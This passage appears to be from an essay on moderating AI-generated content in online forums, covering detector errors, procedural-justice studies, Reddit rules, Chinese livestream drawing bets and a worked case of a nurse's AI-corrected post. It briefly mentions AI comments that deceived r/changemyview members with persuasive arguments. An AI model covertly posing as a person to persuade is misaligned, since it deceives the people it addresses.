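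Combining signs of AI use works only if they are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moderators check the 64 flagged posts from the earlier example against each poster's account history. If the history looks suspicious for 80% of AI posters and 10% of honest ones, 36 AI posts and about 2 human posts fail both checks. If moderators remove only those posts, about 5% of removals are mistakes, down from 30%.

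A second detector, or a moderator who thinks the text "sounds like AI", may add much less evidence than the first detector, because both may react to the same formal style. Account history is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how someone writes, although it counts against newcomers.

Moderators can judge posts by quality or conduct when their community has standards they can check without knowing who or what wrote them. An r/AskHistorians moderator who removes an answer for citing an invented source is right whether a chatbot or a careless student invented it. The same is true of a moderator who acts against a user for posting twenty advertisements in an hour. Wikipedia's refusal to punish editors for style alone depends on such standards.

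Judging posts by quality instead of authorship fails when members object to AI itself. A competent chatbot story on r/WritingPrompts breaks no quality standard but defeats the subreddit's purpose, so moderators have to consider who wrote it. The AI comments that deceived r/changemyview would also have been hard to remove on quality grounds, since many were persuasive and none looked like spam.

Moderators who believe a post is AI-made but can't prove it may also judge it generic or low-effort and remove it for that reason, so a guess about authorship can lead to removal under a quality rule. People who write in that style still have their posts removed, and they have less chance to contest the decision, because drafts can show who wrote a post but not whether it is interesting. To prevent this, moderators have to apply the same quality standard to members they have never suspected of using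 AI.

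## When user attitudes make a moderation decision legitimate

People also accept decisions against them more readily when moderators hold every member to the same standard. Tom Tyler has long studied why people obey courts and the police. He and others argue that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides, and accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair. They judge fairness mainly by whether they could give their side of the story, and whether the authority applied its rules openly and consistently, treated them with respect, and seemed to mean well.

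### Fair treatment or a welcome result

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, tested this idea by surveying people whom Twitter had recently made delete a post for hate, abuse or promoting self-harm. Of these, 10,487 started the survey. They rated Twitter on points such as whether it had explained its decision, considered their point of view and treated everyone alike. These ratings were a stronger predictor of whether people thought the process was fair than their agreement with the decision was (standardised coefficients of 0.52 and 0.35). People who thought the process was fair were less likely to break the rules in the next 90 days, but the link was weak, and the whole model explained about 3% of the variation in reoffending.

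Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, got nearly the opposite result. They showed American Facebook users a post with a randomly chosen moderation decision, and varied whether a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had supposedly made it. On a 20-point scale of legitimacy, whether participants agreed with the decision changed their ratings by up to 7.4 points. The largest gap between decision-makers was 1.8 points, between the experts and the algorithm. Participants also rated juries of ordinary users below experts, and many feared that jurors would impose their own views.

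Katsaros and colleagues surveyed people who had lost a post and could say how Twitter had treated them, while Pan and colleagues surveyed onlookers, who knew only who had made the decision and had no hearing or explanation to judge. Most members of a forum are onlookers too. Those who dislike AI posts will tend to approve of a removal because they wanted the post gone, and they seldom learn whether the moderator was right. Their approval is poor evidence that the person who lost the post has any reason to accept the removal.

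Explaining a removal seems to help users follow the rules afterwards. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, from Yale Law School's Social Media Governance Initiative, summarises a study of 32 million Reddit posts. People who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and the study estimated that explaining every removal would cut the likelihood of another by 20%. Moderators who explain removals may differ from others in ways that account for this, but a Facebook experiment by Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues, in *Social media governance*, supports the finding. Randomly chosen users who learned about the rules in the week after Facebook removed their posts went on to break slightly fewer rules and submit fewer appeals.

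Longer explanations aren't always better. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied what Reddit users did after 11.8 million removal notices between 2021 and 2025. Notices that explained the moderators' reasoning were associated with less repeated rule-breaking when the problem was formatting, which a poster can easily correct. When moderators had removed a post for poor quality, longer notices were associated with more repeated rule-breaking. Someone accused of using AI because of their natural style has nothing to correct, so a long explanation of why they sound like a chatbot may only make them angrier.

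Users were also most likely to post less after a notice from the moderators' shared team account, and least likely after one from a bot. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a team account makes an appeal feel hopeless. The notices were not assigned at random, and bots mostly enforce routine limits on new accounts, but the gap appeared for every kind of violation.

Better behaviour after a removal doesn't prove that the person accepted the decision. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that removing a comment on r/changemyview reduced its author's later rule-breaking, but did not establish that removal caused any other improvement. A person accused of using AI can avoid further trouble by leaving or by hiding their AI use better.

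People can also accept a wrong decision. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) observed that improving moderation and improving people's opinion of it are often separate tasks. A courteous notice, for example, may lead someone to accept a mistake. A process gives people good reason to accept its results only if it can correct its mistakes, and another interviewee said that since errors are inevitable, "you have to have a good appeals process".

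### Trial by drawing

Some Chinese art fans have created their own hearings to judge whether an artist used AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had taken part in an "AI duidu", or drawing bet, in a community that buys and sells anime-style pictures. Someone who suspects an artist of using AI challenges them to draw a new picture on a livestream, on a subject that the accuser sets or helps to choose. Both sides often leave money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the artist's price. Recognised artists and experienced customers then vote on whether AI made the disputed picture. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that it had.

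The accused artist can respond, and voters see how the artist works instead of guessing from a finished picture. But the rules aren't consistent. Some bets had no written agreement, and some rules changed during the livestream or after the result. One artist learned only after losing that finishing the picture and proving it was handmade wasn't enough to win. People may treat a refusal to draw live as an admission of guilt, although one accuser pointed out that plenty of artists are socially anxious. Drawing well on camera also doesn't prove that the artist made the earlier picture without AI.

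The accuser won every completed bet the interviewees had taken part in. Only three interviewees had been accused, so this doesn't show how often artists clear their names. But the case does show that many community members can take part in a decision and still treat the accused person unfairly.

### Rules and opinions of moderators

Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, compared 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits with what members wrote publicly about how those subreddits were run. They recovered the rules from archived pages from April 2018 to December 2023 and used GPT-4o to sort them by tone and subject. Another language model classified 3.8 million posts and comments about governance as positive, neutral or negative. In the average subreddit, 32% were negative and 11% positive.

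After adjusting for each subreddit's size and topic, the researchers found more positive discussion where rules told members what to do, and more negative discussion where rules told them what not to do. Rules that mentioned bans were also associated with more negative discussion. AI rules on Reddit are almost all prohibitions, so moderators might do better with "Write in your own words" than with "No AI".

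This is only a correlation, however, and Leibmann and colleagues did not examine AI rules separately. Moderators often write prohibitions in response to problems, so subreddits with more conflict may end up with more prohibitions. The researchers think other factors they didn't adjust for very likely matter too, and they warn that members' public comments may not match their private opinions.

They also looked at 6,645 occasions when moderators added a rule. Afterwards the positive share of the discussion rose by 0.6 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.8, but the change faded after about six months. A new AI ban might bring a similar temporary rise in goodwill, though some of it might have returned anyway, since members tend to calm down after whatever incident prompted the rule.

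Moderators may lose goodwill by enforcing the rule. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, examined 1.89 million posts and comments about moderators from 2020 and 2021. In most types of subreddit, except news, removing an extra 3% of content was associated with a 9-percentage-point rise in the negative share of this discussion. Members also thought better of moderators who had been active in the community before and during their time in the role. This is also a correlation, but it fits the survey of r/changemyview in which members supported the rules more than the way moderators applied them.

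### The case for banning what members dislike

A subreddit can ban cat pictures because its members are tired of them, without giving anyone much reason to complain. The people who built and maintain the forum may decide what it is for, and anyone who wants to post cat pictures can do so elsewhere. Lloyd and colleagues defend AI bans in a similar way, regarding decisions about AI as central to a community's self-determination and pointing out that people who disagree with their moderators can join another subreddit.

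Users' freedom to leave justifies a community's rules only to the extent that they have good alternatives. Someone who wants to post AI pictures can go to r/aiArt. A programmer unhappy with Stack Overflow in 2023 had nowhere comparable to go, so its moderators needed better reasons for their rules than moderators of a small subreddit with many rivals do. The argument is also weak for companies such as Meta, because their users don't write the rules and the companies have their own AI tools to promote.

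Majority support doesn't justify every rule. If most members of a forum found foreigners' English tiresome, that wouldn't entitle them to exclude foreigners. A ban on AI text is harder to classify because it applies to posts, like a ban on cat pictures, but some people need AI to write a post much more than others do.

Communities have a stronger case for banning AI text when it defeats their purpose, as it does at r/changemyview and r/WritingPrompts. Moderators there can point to something members would lose, which gives even a member who enjoys AI writing a reason to accept the ban. In a subreddit for funny pictures of birds, moderators might be able to cite only members' dislike of AI images. That is probably enough when a ban inconveniences people only slightly, but not when it keeps someone from participating.

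### Objections and replies

Members may dislike the AI label more than the text. People rate the same text lower when told that AI wrote it, and Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred AI images overall but marked down whichever ones they believed were AI-made. A ban can still be reasonable when readers can't tell the difference, because they may care where something came from, as the anime fans do when they pay for an artist's effort as well as a picture. The label's effect on ratings is a bigger problem for moderators who justify a ban by poor quality, because their dislike of AI may have affected their judgement. They could check by asking members to rate posts without telling them which ones AI wrote.

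A vocal minority may also have made the decision, as when a few dozen editors settled Wikipedia's rule. Many members keep their opinions to themselves. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), people rated their likelihood of sharing an opinion in a subreddit at 3.9 out of 7 on average, and of upvoting it at 5.5. An anonymous poll may therefore reach people who would never comment in a thread.

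Still, silent members may well favour the ban. A forum that needed votes from most of its members to adopt a rule would hardly ever adopt one, including a rule that allowed AI. Members can reasonably expect advance notice, a chance to object and a way to reopen the question. The moderators of r/opensource offered a way to reopen it only after a backlash.

A ban on AI-generated text burdens people who find writing in English difficult much more than it burdens fluent writers. Moderators can reduce this burden by allowing AI translation and correction, or by telling members that clumsy English is welcome. But if editing is allowed, people who paste in chatbot answers can claim that they only used the chatbot to fix their grammar. A community may decide that an exception isn't worth the trouble, but it should ask the people who would need one, since fluent members are likely to underestimate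 what those people would lose.

Moderators also can't enforce an AI ban evenly, because detectors and human judges miss many AI posts and flag some human ones. These errors also give a moderator who dislikes someone an excuse to remove their work. This is a serious objection to harsh penalties based on suspicion, but a weaker one to the rule itself, because many people follow a rule once they know about it. Seven of the moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said that AI posts had become less common after they introduced rules, although nobody has checked this independently. A forum can ask everyone not to post AI text and still punish only clear cases.

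### What better models would change

Some objections to AI content concern faults that developers can fix. Others would apply to a flawless model.

| Objection | Effect of better models |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | Weakens, as models make fewer mistakes |
| Dull or clumsy prose | Weakens, as the writing improves |
| Loss of human contact | None, because the reader still isn't hearing from a person |
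| Loss of practice at a skill | None, because the poster still hasn't done the work |
| Deception | May grow, because better imitations are harder to spot |
| Too many posts to check | Depends on the cost of checking compared with the cost of posting |

Lloyd and colleagues also expect technical progress to deal with complaints about accuracy and prose. They think it might even answer objections to training on artists' work without consent, though companies would also have to change where they get their material. The objections about contact and practice could still fade if people's attitudes changed and they came to regard chatbots as they regard spellcheckers. But Lloyd and colleagues think the opposite could happen too, with some people seeking out communities that refuse AI.

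The burden on moderators is the hardest to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum receives 20 AI answers a day and a volunteer needs six minutes to check each one, or two hours in total. If half the answers are wrong, the volunteer finds ten bad ones. If a better model reduces the errors to one in 20, the volunteer still spends two hours checking but finds only one, so skipping the checks does less harm. Cheaper models could also raise the number of answers to 200, while software that reliably checks citations could cut the time per answer to one minute. The burden grows if the number of answers rises faster than the checking time falls.

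Moderators should review a ban that rests on accuracy as models improve. Stack Overflow's policy still gives its moderators' reasons from December 2022. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, so the site could defend the ban better if it tested current answers or gave another reason. r/WritingPrompts doesn't need to do this because its ban never depended on AI-generated stories being bad.

### A nurse's post on a debate forum

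Suppose Marta, a nurse in Brazil, joins an English-language debate forum and argues that hospitals should abolish twelve-hour shifts. She drafts the post in English and asks a chatbot to correct it, and the chatbot rewrites about half of her sentences. The forum's rule is "No AI-generated content". A detector flags the post, and a moderator removes it with a one-line notice from the team account.

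If members discussed a rule on AI-generated content for two weeks and two thirds of those who voted supported it, the moderators have good grounds for enforcing it. But many voters may not have thought that "AI-generated" covered a nurse's post whose English had been corrected by AI. The vote can't settle what the rule means in a case the voters never considered.

**Does the rule fit the forum's purpose?** People come to argue with others who believe what they post, so a ban on chatbot opinions fits that purpose. But Marta believes her argument, so removing it deprives members of the kind of opponent they came for. If she had asked the chatbot for a controversial opinion and posted the answer, removing it would have served the forum's purpose, however good the argument was.

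**What evidence did the moderator use?** The moderator used a detector, which was probably right about the wording, but what matters on a debate forum is whose argument it was. Marta's first draft would be much better evidence of that. Her replies to other members would also help, since someone who has worked those shifts can answer awkward questions about them, although she could get a chatbot's help with her replies too.

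For Marta to be able to appeal, the removal notice should name the rule, explain why the moderator suspected AI and invite her to send her draft. A different moderator should then read what she sends. SMGI's researchers recommend letting people write a response instead of just pressing a button, because people value being able to explain themselves even when the decision stands. But Marta also needs the second moderator to be willing to restore the post.

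The removal wasn't legitimate, even if most members would have approved of it. The forum was entitled to its rule, but the rule didn't clearly cover what Marta did, and the moderator never asked whose argument it was.

The answer would be different if the rule had expressly banned AI-edited text, as the one on Hacker News does. Marta would then have broken it, and the detector's result would have been relevant, though not conclusive. The moderators could fairly have removed the post and invited her to post her own version, mistakes included. Banning her for a first offence would still have been hard to justify, since she could easily have fixed the post and the forum would have lost someone with a real opinion to argue about.
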